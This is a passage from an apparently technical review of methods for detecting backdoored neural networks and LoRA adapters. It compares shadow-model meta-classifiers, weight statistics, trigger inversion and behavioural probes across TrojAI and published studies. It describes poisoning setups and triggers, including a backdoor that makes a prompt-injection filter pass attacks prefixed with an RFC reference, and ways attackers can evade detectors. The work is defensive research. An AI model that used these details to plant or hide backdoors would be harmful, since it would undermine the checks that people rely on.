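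Their measurements fit the argument. When they poisoned 5% of a CIFAR-10 model's training data with a blended trigger, the model reached 53% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy fell to 48% at 10% poisoning and 40% at 20%. In another test, accuracy fell from 33% to 24% when the backdoor had two target classes instead of one. These figures don't establish the explanation, because heavier poisoning could also make the model's features worse in ways unrelated to the shape of the regions.

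BPROM still uses shadow models to learn what the signal looks like:

1. Train 10 clean and 10 poisoned shadow models on a small clean dataset, between 1% and 10% of the benchmark's test images. All the poisoned ones use the same type of attack.
2. For each shadow model, learn a border that adapts it to a second public dataset, usually STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes).
3. Run every adapted shadow model on the same sample of images from the second dataset and join the outputs into one list per model, as in MNTD. Train a random forest, which takes a vote among 10,000 decision trees, to separate clean from poisoned.
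4. Learn a border for the target, run it on the same images and give its outputs to the random forest.

The defender can use gradients to learn the borders for the shadow models but not for a black-box target. For the target, BPROM tries many candidate borders and keeps the ones that work best. This must take far more queries than the ten that MNTD needs, which could matter if the target is a paid service or limits how much each user can query it.

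In the main test, Huang and colleagues used 30 clean and 30 backdoored ResNet18 networks as targets. BPROM scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 against each of eight attacks, although its poisoned shadow models contained only one type of attack. It averaged 0.98 on both traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.96 on ImageNet. Its lowest ImageNet score was 0.83, against an attack designed to leave few traces in the feature space. Training with 20 shadow models took 4.8 hours on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Results were worse with fewer shadow models. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.87 with ten and 0.67 with two.

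Huang and colleagues compare these high figures with MNTD's 0.92 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10. But they took MNTD's figures from Xu and colleagues, who had tested it on smaller and much less accurate networks, so the two detectors were not tested on the same models.

BPROM's perfect scores at a low poisoning rate are hard to reconcile with its weaker results at some higher rates. The main test used blended triggers in 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and BPROM found every backdoored model. In a separate experiment with the same kind of trigger, the AUC was 0.61 at 5% poisoning, 0.93 at 10% and 1.00 at 20%. The backdoors worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs at all three levels.

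In an experiment with smaller triggers, one attack produced a backdoor that worked on only 1.6% of triggered inputs, yet BPROM still separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly. A backdoor this weak should not have put the attacker's class next to all the others, so BPROM may have detected some other difference between the two groups, much as MNTD picked up differences in training length.

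BPROM's performance also depends on the choice of second dataset. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with photographs of house numbers, the average AUC for traffic-sign models fell to 0.90, and the AUC for an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image was 0.50. They also acknowledge that BPROM struggles with all-to-all backdoors, which shift each class to a different wrong label. Such a backdoor has no single target class whose region must touch the regions of all the other classes.

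### How the early scores have held up

Qiu and colleagues found that training the clean targets for longer could reduce MNTD to guessing. They also judge MNTD unsuitable for deciding whether a particular model is poisoned, even when the detector's AUC is good. Such a decision needs a threshold, which a good AUC doesn't supply. Of the three detectors they examined, they rank MNTD as the least robust and Neural Cleanse, which lost all six comparisons in the original test, as the most robust. Even so, Neural Cleanse failed on seven of the eight combinations of large network and dataset that they tried.

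Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a broader re-test in *ArcGen*. They gave each detector 256 clean and 256 poisoned shadow models of each of three architectures, then tested it on target models. The table gives the AUC for patch triggers on two of those architectures. ArcGen is their own detector. MM-BD is an existing detector that needs no shadow models. For each class, it measures how far that class's score can rise above all the others, and it treats an unusually large margin as a sign of a backdoor.

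| Task and architecture | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | MM-BD | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SENet18 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Digits, ResNet18 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, SENet18 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Traffic signs, SENet18 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

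The CIFAR-10 scores are far below the original scores of 0.92 for MNTD on patches and 1.00 for the litmus patterns. Weak shadow models can't be the reason, because the defender had 45% of the training data and the clean shadow models were as accurate as the clean targets, at about 90%. Several other things had changed: each detector had to cover three architectures at once, the targets were much more accurate than those in Xu and colleagues' test, and the older detectors were run by researchers proposing a competing one. The results don't show which of these changes mattered most. MNTD and the litmus patterns generally did even worse on architectures missing from the shadow set.

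MM-BD, a fixed rule, beat MNTD in five of the six rows without the need to train 1,536 models, which counts against the shadow-model approach. But on three vision transformers, a newer type of image network, MM-BD scored close to chance, while ArcGen scored between 0.80 and 0.88. MM-BD's scores also vary widely depending on who runs the test. On ResNet18 traffic-sign models with patch triggers, Yang and colleagues report 0.96 and Huang and colleagues report 0.57. This gap is a reason to be cautious about any table in which researchers compare their own detector with other people's.

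ArcGen keeps MNTD's tuned queries and adds a small network between the target's outputs and the classifier. During training, another network learns to predict each shadow model's architecture from the processed outputs, and ArcGen learns to make those predictions fail. A second addition to the loss makes features more similar for poisoned models that share an attack but differ in architecture. Both additions are meant to remove information about the architecture while keeping information about the backdoor. On traffic signs with patch triggers, the overall AUC across familiar and unfamiliar architectures was 0.87, against 0.75 for MNTD. The additions helped only when the small network processed the outputs first. The AUC fell to 0.74 when Yang and colleagues removed both additions, and to 0.54 when they kept them but applied them to the target's raw outputs, moving the small network into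 the classifier.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) criticize trained detectors such as MNTD. They object that many detection methods rely heavily on known types of attack and that researchers evaluate them only on fixed combinations of dataset, model and backdoor. They too have a competing detector, but the re-tests support their criticism. The early scores were accurate for the models in the original experiments but were a poor guide to how the detectors would perform on models trained by someone else.

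Detectors that read a model's outputs may also work less well on models with fewer classes. In one of the TrojAI programme's image rounds, Reese and colleagues found that the competing teams' detectors struggled with such models. Those detectors used many different methods, but one that reads outputs may struggle because ten queries to a two-class model give it at most 20 numbers, compared with 100 for a ten-class model. Xu and colleagues' results are mixed. Their main test included two tasks with two classes, and MNTD had its lowest score in that test on film reviews but was nearly perfect on electricity records.

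Some recent work does not use tuned queries. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes HTell, a detector that feeds random noise into a model's head, its final part, and compares the responses class by class. It uses no data or gradients. Kolouri and colleagues had found noise almost useless on harder tasks, but they fed it in as input images, so it had to pass through every layer. HTell requires access to the inside of the model, and a defender with that access does not have to rely on the model's answers.

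## Detectors that look at a model's weights

A defender who has downloaded a model can give the meta-classifier features computed from the model's weights instead of its answers. This kind of detector never runs the model and requires no knowledge of what the inputs and outputs mean, so much the same code can check an image classifier, a malware detector or a game-playing agent.

A poisoned network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weights might be larger than a clean network's. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested this on image classifiers from the September 2022 round of the TrojAI programme. For each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix), they computed the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped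 so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. But a random forest given each tensor's norm separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so the individual norms contain evidence of poisoning that is lost in the average.

The other simple option is to train a classifier on all of a model's weights. *MLDS* (2021) reports high accuracy on four of five kinds of network, using ordinary classifiers trained on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks of each kind. On the fifth kind, the clean and backdoored networks showed no visible separation. Later work explains one reason raw weights can fail.

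### Shuffled units

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, −x)

With the incoming weights first and the outgoing weights second, its weight vector is (2, −1, 3, 5). Now swap the two hidden units, so that each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weight:

f(x) = 5·max(0, −x) + 3·max(0, 2x)

The weight vector is now (−1, 2, 5, 3). Every number has moved, but the function is the same. Both versions return 6 for x = 1 and 5 for x = −1.

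Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) traces this property, called permutation symmetry, to an observation by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units, and the total for a network is the product across its layers. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) adds that reordering preserves the local shape of the loss landscape, the surface that training descends. Training from random weights is therefore as likely to end at one ordering as at another.

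A linear classifier assigns one coefficient to each position in the weight vector. If the backdoor depends on one hidden unit, and that unit is the third in one model and the ninetieth in the next, no single coefficient can detect it in both. An attacker can also shuffle the units without affecting the backdoor.

The usual remedy is to use features that stay the same when the units move. Each choice loses something:

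| Features | What they keep | What they discard |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted tensor | Every weight value | Which units each weight connects |
| Histogram | The number of weights in each range | The connections and the exact values |
| Singular values | Part of the relation between a matrix's rows and columns | Which units are involved, and how one layer connects to the next |
| Permutation-invariant network | Whatever its layers can compute from the raw weights | The order of the units, plus any pattern too complex for its layers |

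Sorting removes the meaningless difference between the two versions of the two-unit network, but it can also hide a real difference between functions. Both versions sort to (−1, 2) for the incoming weights and (3, 5) for the outgoing ones. The network 5·max(0, 2x) + 3·max(0, −x) sorts to the same values, but it returns 10 for x = 1 instead of 6.

Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and they can distinguish matrices that have the same sorted entries. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same sorted entries as one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the first has singular values 1 and 1, and the second has 1.41 and 0. Convolutional layers in image networks store weights in four-dimensional tensors, which the defender has to flatten into matrices before computing singular values. Reese and colleagues point out that different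 ways of flattening them give different singular values.

A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) combined many such features. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, it computed the minimum, maximum, mean, norms, rank and singular values of the weights, then trained a random forest or similar classifier on these features.

### Linear weight classification, step by step

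Huster and colleagues returned to individual weights and asked whether a flat boundary in weight space could separate clean models from poisoned ones. Their method trains a separate classifier for each architecture:

1. **Subtract a reference model.** In most TrojAI rounds, the organisers fine-tuned all models of one architecture from the same pretrained model. Subtracting its weights leaves the change that fine-tuning made.
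2. **Normalise.** Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. **Select tensors.** Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, measure its AUC on models held back from training, and keep the 25 best tensors.
4. **Select weights.** Use each remaining weight k as a detector by itself and compute σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|. Keep the 1,000 weights with the largest σₖ. A weight that tends to be lower in poisoned models is as useful as one that tends to be higher, so an AUC of 0.2 counts as much as 0.8.
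5. **Fit a logistic regression.** With z for the 1,000 selected values, θ for their coefficients and c for a constant, the probability of poisoning is p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ·z + c)). A penalty keeps the coefficients small, and repeated tests on held-out models set its strength.

The first step, the subtraction, does not help a linear classifier by itself, because it shifts every model's weights by the same amount. It helps when combined with the second step because it makes the standard deviation reflect how much fine-tuning changed the tensor, rather than mostly the pretrained weights that all the models share. When Huster and colleagues left out the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

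The third step keeps large tensors from crowding out small ones. A language model may have a normalisation layer with 64 values and an embedding matrix with 20 million, and the small layer may be more informative. Chance patterns are a serious problem in a matrix that large. With 11 clean and 12 poisoned models, a 20-million-weight matrix that contained no information about poisoning would still have, on average, about 30 weights that separated the two groups perfectly.

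The table gives the AUC on TrojAI's hidden test models. The last column is the best result from any other entry on the public leaderboard.

| Round | Task | Example models | Linear classification | ICSI's statistics | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | Not reported | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | Not reported | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
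| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for such a simple method, especially since Huster and colleagues ran it unchanged on every round while most competitors tailored their entries. ICSI's statistics also reached an AUC of 0.99 on two of the three rounds of malware detectors, but 0.72 on the third.

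The exception is round 13, where linear classification did no better than guessing. The test models in that round had different triggers from the example models and came from a different distribution. Only one technique scored above 0.8, and it worked by searching for the trigger.

TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that gives every model a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. In round 16, linear classification ranked the models well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than giving every model 0.5. In round 13, its cross-entropy was worse, at 1.14.

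The method generally needs about 50 example models per classifier, far fewer than the thousands in the early shadow sets, but a defender needs that many for each combination of architecture and task. Round 9, on language models, had 210 example models for nine combinations, or about 23 each, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the released test models to the training data, every classifier scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

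### When sorting helps and when it hurts

Huster and colleagues compared sorted and unsorted weights on two collections of models. The TrojAI round 11 models started from shared pretrained weights, while those in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose backdoors were designed to evade detection, started from random weights.

| Starting point | Architecture and task | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
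|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | ResNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | Vision transformer, German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Shared pretrained model | MobileNet, round 11 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Shared pretrained model | ResNet, round 11 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
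| Shared pretrained model | Vision transformer, round 11 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

This is probably because fine-tuning leaves most units with roughly the same function they had in the pretrained model. The third unit in one fine-tuned ResNet then corresponds to the third unit in another, and sorting discards useful information about position. Networks that start from different random weights have no such correspondence, so sorting them mostly removes noise. In a further test with 400 clothing classifiers trained from random weights, 20 example models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 after sorting, while detection from unsorted weights was very poor.

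The explanation doesn't cover every result. The CIFAR-100 networks started from random weights, yet the unsorted detector classified them perfectly. The reinforcement-learning agents in rounds 14 and 16 also started from random weights, and the unsorted version scored 1.00 and 0.89 on them, compared with 1.00 and 0.87 for the sorted one. Perhaps those backdoors shifted most of the weights in a tensor slightly in the same direction, which would be visible at every position whether or not the weights were sorted. Sorting also doesn't always hurt detection on fine-tuned models. On the leaderboard for round 11, both versions scored 0.99, while in round 15 sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

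Huster and colleagues tried to undo the shuffling by matching each model's units to those of a common model. They also tried several other representations, and none of these methods reliably beat sorting.

### Networks that take weights as input

A meta-classifier can also be a larger neural network that learns its own features from the raw weights, rather than relying on fixed methods such as sorting and histograms. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained one on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image networks for CIFAR-10. It was more than 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, but they report only "some success" on backdoors from outside that distribution.

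SRI International, another TrojAI team, designed a network whose output cannot change when units change places. The method starts from a general function of the weights and works out which of its coefficients have to be equal. For three weights x₀, x₁ and x₂, the expansion up to second order is

g = a + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

It has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If g must give the same answer for every ordering, then all the bᵢ must be equal. So must the three coefficients of the squares (call them c₀), and the six coefficients of products of different weights (c₁). The function becomes

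g = a + b·Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁)·Σxᵢ² + c₁·(Σxᵢ)² + …

Only four coefficients remain, and there would still be four for a million weights instead of about a trillion.

For a weight matrix X, whose rows and columns can be permuted independently, the useful terms include third-order ones such as Σₖₗ XᵢₖXₗₖXₗⱼ. This sum compares row i with every other row, so it preserves the kind of relation between units that sorting destroys. SRI's network alternates sums and products like these with small ordinary networks. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) describes a simpler building block that uses weighted row and column sums.

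The designs did not beat simpler features. The raw-weight version needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. SRI tested it on only one round, whose models were PDF malware detectors with a few small layers. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for SRI's version using 100-bin histograms of weights and singular values, and 0.99 for ICSI's hand-picked statistics. In round 11, SRI's histogram version scored 0.68, compared with 0.99 for linear classification.

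SRI suspects two causes. Its networks ignored the order of the layers so that they could handle unfamiliar architectures, which may have discarded too much information, and the histograms may have contained too little. Having too few examples could be a third cause, since Langosco and colleagues had roughly 4,000 networks of one kind to learn from and a TrojAI team had a few hundred at most.

### Checking only the final layer

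Some weight detectors need few or no shadow models because they rely on a theory of where a backdoor must appear in the weights. The last layer of an image classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying the network's internal features by that class's row of weights and adding a constant called the bias. The classifier then picks the class with the highest score. A backdoor has to make the attacker's class score highest for images of every kind. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that the row for that class tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights when the features can't be negative, as in most common architectures. The team sums each row and applies a standard test for a single outlier. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change a row's sum, so this method avoids the symmetry problem.

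Yu and colleagues found that this rule misses some backdoors because the attacker's class does not always have the largest average weight. In one ResNet18 with a blended trigger, training had raised that class's bias instead. Other models had unusual tails in the distribution of their weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of the last layer and compares them with what is expected of clean models. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, it caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. It should suit image classifiers best, since it relies on a last layer with one row per class and an attacker who targets one of those classes.

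### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The main alternative in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input pattern that switches its behaviour. For images, the defender starts with clean pictures and uses gradients to adjust a patch until the model assigns the patched pictures to a chosen class, as in Neural Cleanse.

Weight analysis is usually faster than trigger inversion. ICSI's detector checked all the test models of round 14 in about ten minutes. Neural Cleanse has to search every class, and Yu and colleagues put its time on a 250-class model at more than eight days. But some weight detectors are slow, and some inversion tools are fast. In round 13, ICSI's detector computed so many singular values that it ran for 34 hours in total. In round 10, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per object-detection model. Existing inversion tools needed about 50 hours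 on average, while a new one called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds because it searches only the most promising pairs of classes and parts of the image. ODSCAN was also the method that succeeded in round 13. None of these times include making the example models that a trained weight classifier needs.

A weight classifier gives only a probability, with no evidence that the model's owner could check, whereas trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that the defender can stamp on fresh images to see whether the model misbehaves. This test isn't always conclusive, because clean models also have patches that fool them.

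A result from November 2026 weakens this contrast. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from fine-tuned language models without running them. The method needs the base model, at least six clean fine-tunes of it (one serves as the reference), and no poisoned examples:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW.
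2. For each token k in the vocabulary (a word or piece of a word), take the vector xₖ that represents it at a given layer of the trusted base model, and compute σ(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖. This measures how strongly the difference in weights acts on that token.
3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and convert each σ(k) to a standard score: z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k))/s(k), where μ(k) and s(k) are the clean mean and standard deviation.
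4. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The third step is essential because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, on two models with about 360 million parameters each, it found an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The token is a lead but does not show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the formula can train the model to defeat it.

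Model size is the most serious concern for weight analysis. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, ICSI's detector became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. Adding a backdoor to a small network that needs all its weights for its task changes those weights noticeably, while a large network can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in round 9, where question-answering models based on the smaller Electra and DistilBERT were easier to judge than those based on RoBERTa. Larger models also produce more features, which require more example models, so part of the decline may come from training the detector on too few models.

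Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew. In the programme's large-language-model round, an inversion method called BAIT achieved an AUC of 1.00 on models with seven billion parameters. BAIT searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that output and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. But the round supplied only 12 example models, and linear classification needs about 50, so it was a poor test of weight analysis at that size. Examining only a small set of changed weights is one way to limit this problem. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters, the small add-ons that many people use to customise language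 models.

Trigger inversion usually assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it can struggle when several triggers lead to the same answer. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and inversion to confirm what the screen flags. If the screen flags 59 of 1,000 models and inversion takes ten minutes per model, inversion would take about ten hours for the flagged models, compared with a week for all of them. However, this approach misses any poisoned model that passes the first screen.

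## Detectors for fine-tuned language models

Almost no defender can train thousands of full language models as shadow models. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 4,096 of them, the number of shadow models MNTD used, would fill about 57 terabytes. The defender would also have to fine-tune each one. Even TrojAI, which had government funding, gave its competitors only 12 example models for its language-model round.

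However, most people who customise an open language model train a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that they can save and share separately from the base model, rather than retraining the whole model. A defender can train many adapters on public instruction data, poison some of them, and so build a shadow set as large as those used to train earlier detectors.

### Why adapters are cheap to train and easier to compare

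LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but with r = 16, B and A together have 131,072. An adapter that changes two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes up about 17 megabytes, so 4,096 of these adapters would fit on a laptop.

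Training an adapter still requires running the whole base model, but the runs can be short. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained dozens of adapters on one desktop machine, each for at most 200 steps of 16 examples.

Adapters also remove much of the noise that makes weight-based detection difficult. The base model is public, so the defender knows exactly what change the publisher made, ΔW = BA. The base model is also frozen, which keeps its hidden units in a fixed order and avoids the problem of shuffled units. Two files with different numbers can still contain the same change, because for any invertible r × r matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A has the same product as B and A. Detectors avoid this problem by computing their features from the product BA.

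### A collection of 13,300 adapters

For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a detector on it. The collection covers seven base models, five variants of LoRA, and tasks that include classifying film reviews and news items, answering questions and following general instructions. Attacks on the review and news adapters used four kinds of trigger: a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, a particular grammatical structure, and a biblical style of writing. Every attack poisoned 5% of the training examples.

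The detector, also called PEFTGuard, classifies adapter weights with very little preprocessing. It computes BA for the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention layer, and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, the stack is 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer shrinks the stack, and a small fully connected network then classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean.

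Sun and colleagues trained on 80% of the adapters and tested on the rest. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100% across 11 combinations of dataset and attack. It stayed in that range when they used other base models, including Llama-2-13B.

They also ran MNTD, which classified 88% of film-review adapters correctly but only 51% of instruction-following adapters, no better than guessing. A few tuned queries may reveal much less about an instruction-following model because it can write almost anything, while a film-review classifier chooses between two answers.

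PEFTGuard's scores come from a favorable test, because the same process produced the training and test adapters. The triggers also vary less than they do in jumbo learning. For example, the fixed-sentence attack used the same sentence throughout a dataset, so the detector could learn the traces of that one backdoor.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

A much smaller detector can do equally well on its own test set. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers and classify them with logistic regression. They reason that a backdoor is a simple rule (one trigger, one response), so the weight change that produces it should be concentrated in a few directions, while an ordinary task should need many.

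The detector examines the four attention matrices in one layer: query, key, value and output. For each of them it does the following:

1. **Shrink the problem.** Factor B = Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A·R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one. Then BA = Q_B·(R_B·R_Aᵀ)·Q_Aᵀ. Multiplying by the Q matrices doesn't change the non-zero singular values, so the detector can compute them from the 16 × 16 matrix in the middle.
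2. **Measure size.** Record the largest singular value σ₁ and the Frobenius norm of ΔW.
3. **Measure concentration.** Record the top share E = σ₁/Σσⱼ, and the entropy H = −Σπⱼ·log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσⱼ.
4. **Measure the tails.** Record the kurtosis K of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

A rank-4 change with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a top share of 0.70 and an entropy of 0.94. If all four values were 2.5, the sum would be the same, but the top share would fall to 0.25 and the entropy would rise to 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to produce the first pattern, with a higher top share and lower entropy.

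The base models Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B each had a separate shadow set of 400 clean adapters (50 for each of eight public datasets) and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data poisoned. The test set for each base model had another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

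The detector classified every test adapter correctly on all three base models, using a threshold chosen in advance on a held-out part of the shadow set. This is a stronger result than an AUC of 1. But the test adapters differed from the training ones mainly in their random seeds. They had the same two triggers and poisoning rates, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used in training. With only 50 clean test adapters per base model, a perfect score is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

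No single statistic explains the result. The table gives the AUC of each statistic used alone on the shadow set, averaged over the four attention matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Top share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

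The best statistic and the most important attention matrix differ from model to model. A repository would therefore need a new set of labelled adapters for every base model it hosts.

### Norms against a behavioural probe

Lelle compared weight statistics with a test of behaviour on 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as "injection" (an attempt to hijack a language model) or "benign". The poisoned adapters labelled an injection as benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. Their training data contained 15 to 24 poisoned examples alongside 546 clean ones.

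The behavioural probe prepends each of 21 phrases to known injections and records how often the adapter classifies the result as benign. One score is the average rate across phrases. The other is the gap between the highest rate and the average, which is large when a single phrase works unusually well. The shadow adapters serve only to set a threshold, so the probe isn't a trained meta-classifier.

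Both scores separated the two groups perfectly, even when the phrases did not include the exact trigger. Other RFC references also set off the backdoor. When Lelle removed every RFC reference, the AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the average.

The weight test computes the Frobenius norm of BA for each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes and adjusts it for matrix size. The standard deviation of those norms, which measures how unevenly the adapter changed the model, also separated the groups perfectly. The test takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. The table shows the results on other base models.

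| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence, because three values will all exceed three others by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics.

The behavioural probe carried over better. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, it classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters correctly, but only one adapter in each group was clean. The probe also depends on guessing something close to the trigger. Lelle trained three more Qwen 1.5B adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With no similar phrase in the probe, their gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter's gap was 0.029. Adding the trigger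 and its variants to the probe raised the poisoned adapters' gaps above 0.6. The clean adapter's gap was then 0.031, which would have been a false alarm at the original threshold of 0.025.

The two weight studies disagree about which measures reveal a backdoor. Lelle found that norms worked best and that measures of spectral concentration were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. One likely reason is the choice of clean adapters. Lelle's all did the same task, so a small increase in norm stood out. The other study's adapters covered eight different tasks, so their norms probably varied much more.

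The location of the backdoor may matter too. Lelle's adapters changed every layer, including the feed-forward blocks. When Lelle replaced the output of one feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 with a clean adapter's output, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 3%. The same test on the attention value matrices never lowered the rate below 47%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters changed only attention matrices, so their backdoors had to be in those matrices.

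### Backdoor or hard training?

MNTD's scores collapsed when clean models had been trained for longer than those in its shadow set, so adapter detectors should be tested for the same problem. They might be measuring how heavily an adapter was trained, or how difficult its data was to fit, rather than whether it has a backdoor.

Extra updates do not explain why the poisoned adapters scored higher in Lelle's experiment, because clean and poisoned adapters had the same limit of 200 steps. But Lelle never varied the length of training, and the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one. A clean adapter trained for 300 steps might well score above the lowest poisoned one.

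Harmless training settings can change the statistic much more than poisoning does. Every clean adapter of rank 32 scored higher than every poisoned adapter of rank 16 in the main comparison. The threshold for rank 16 would flag all the rank-32 adapters and none of the rank-8 ones, whether clean or poisoned. The defender can correct for rank, which is listed in the adapter's configuration file, but a publisher need not disclose the learning rate or the number of training steps.

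Three adapters trained with only 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples are more troubling. Their backdoors didn't work: attack success rates were 0%, 0% and 1.7%, compared with 1.7% for a clean adapter. Yet the spread of their norms exceeded that of every clean adapter. The statistic seems to respond to training on a few contradictory examples, even when no backdoor results. That could still help find poisoned data, but ordinary labelling mistakes might have the same effect, and the experiment had no clean adapters with mislabelled examples to test this.

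This objection applies less to the spectral detector. Multiplying ΔW by a constant changes its norm and largest singular value but not its top share, entropy or kurtosis, which are the three most informative statistics. Longer training that only made the change larger would therefore not affect those three.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found traces of the attacker's output in some of the weights. They took the strongest direction in Llama's output matrix, translated it into vocabulary tokens, and looked for pieces of the word "HACKED" among the top 20. At 5% poisoning, the first such piece ranked between fourth and fifth on average. No pieces appeared for clean adapters, and they were nearly always absent at 1% poisoning. The detector still caught the 1% adapters, so its detections must have depended on something else.

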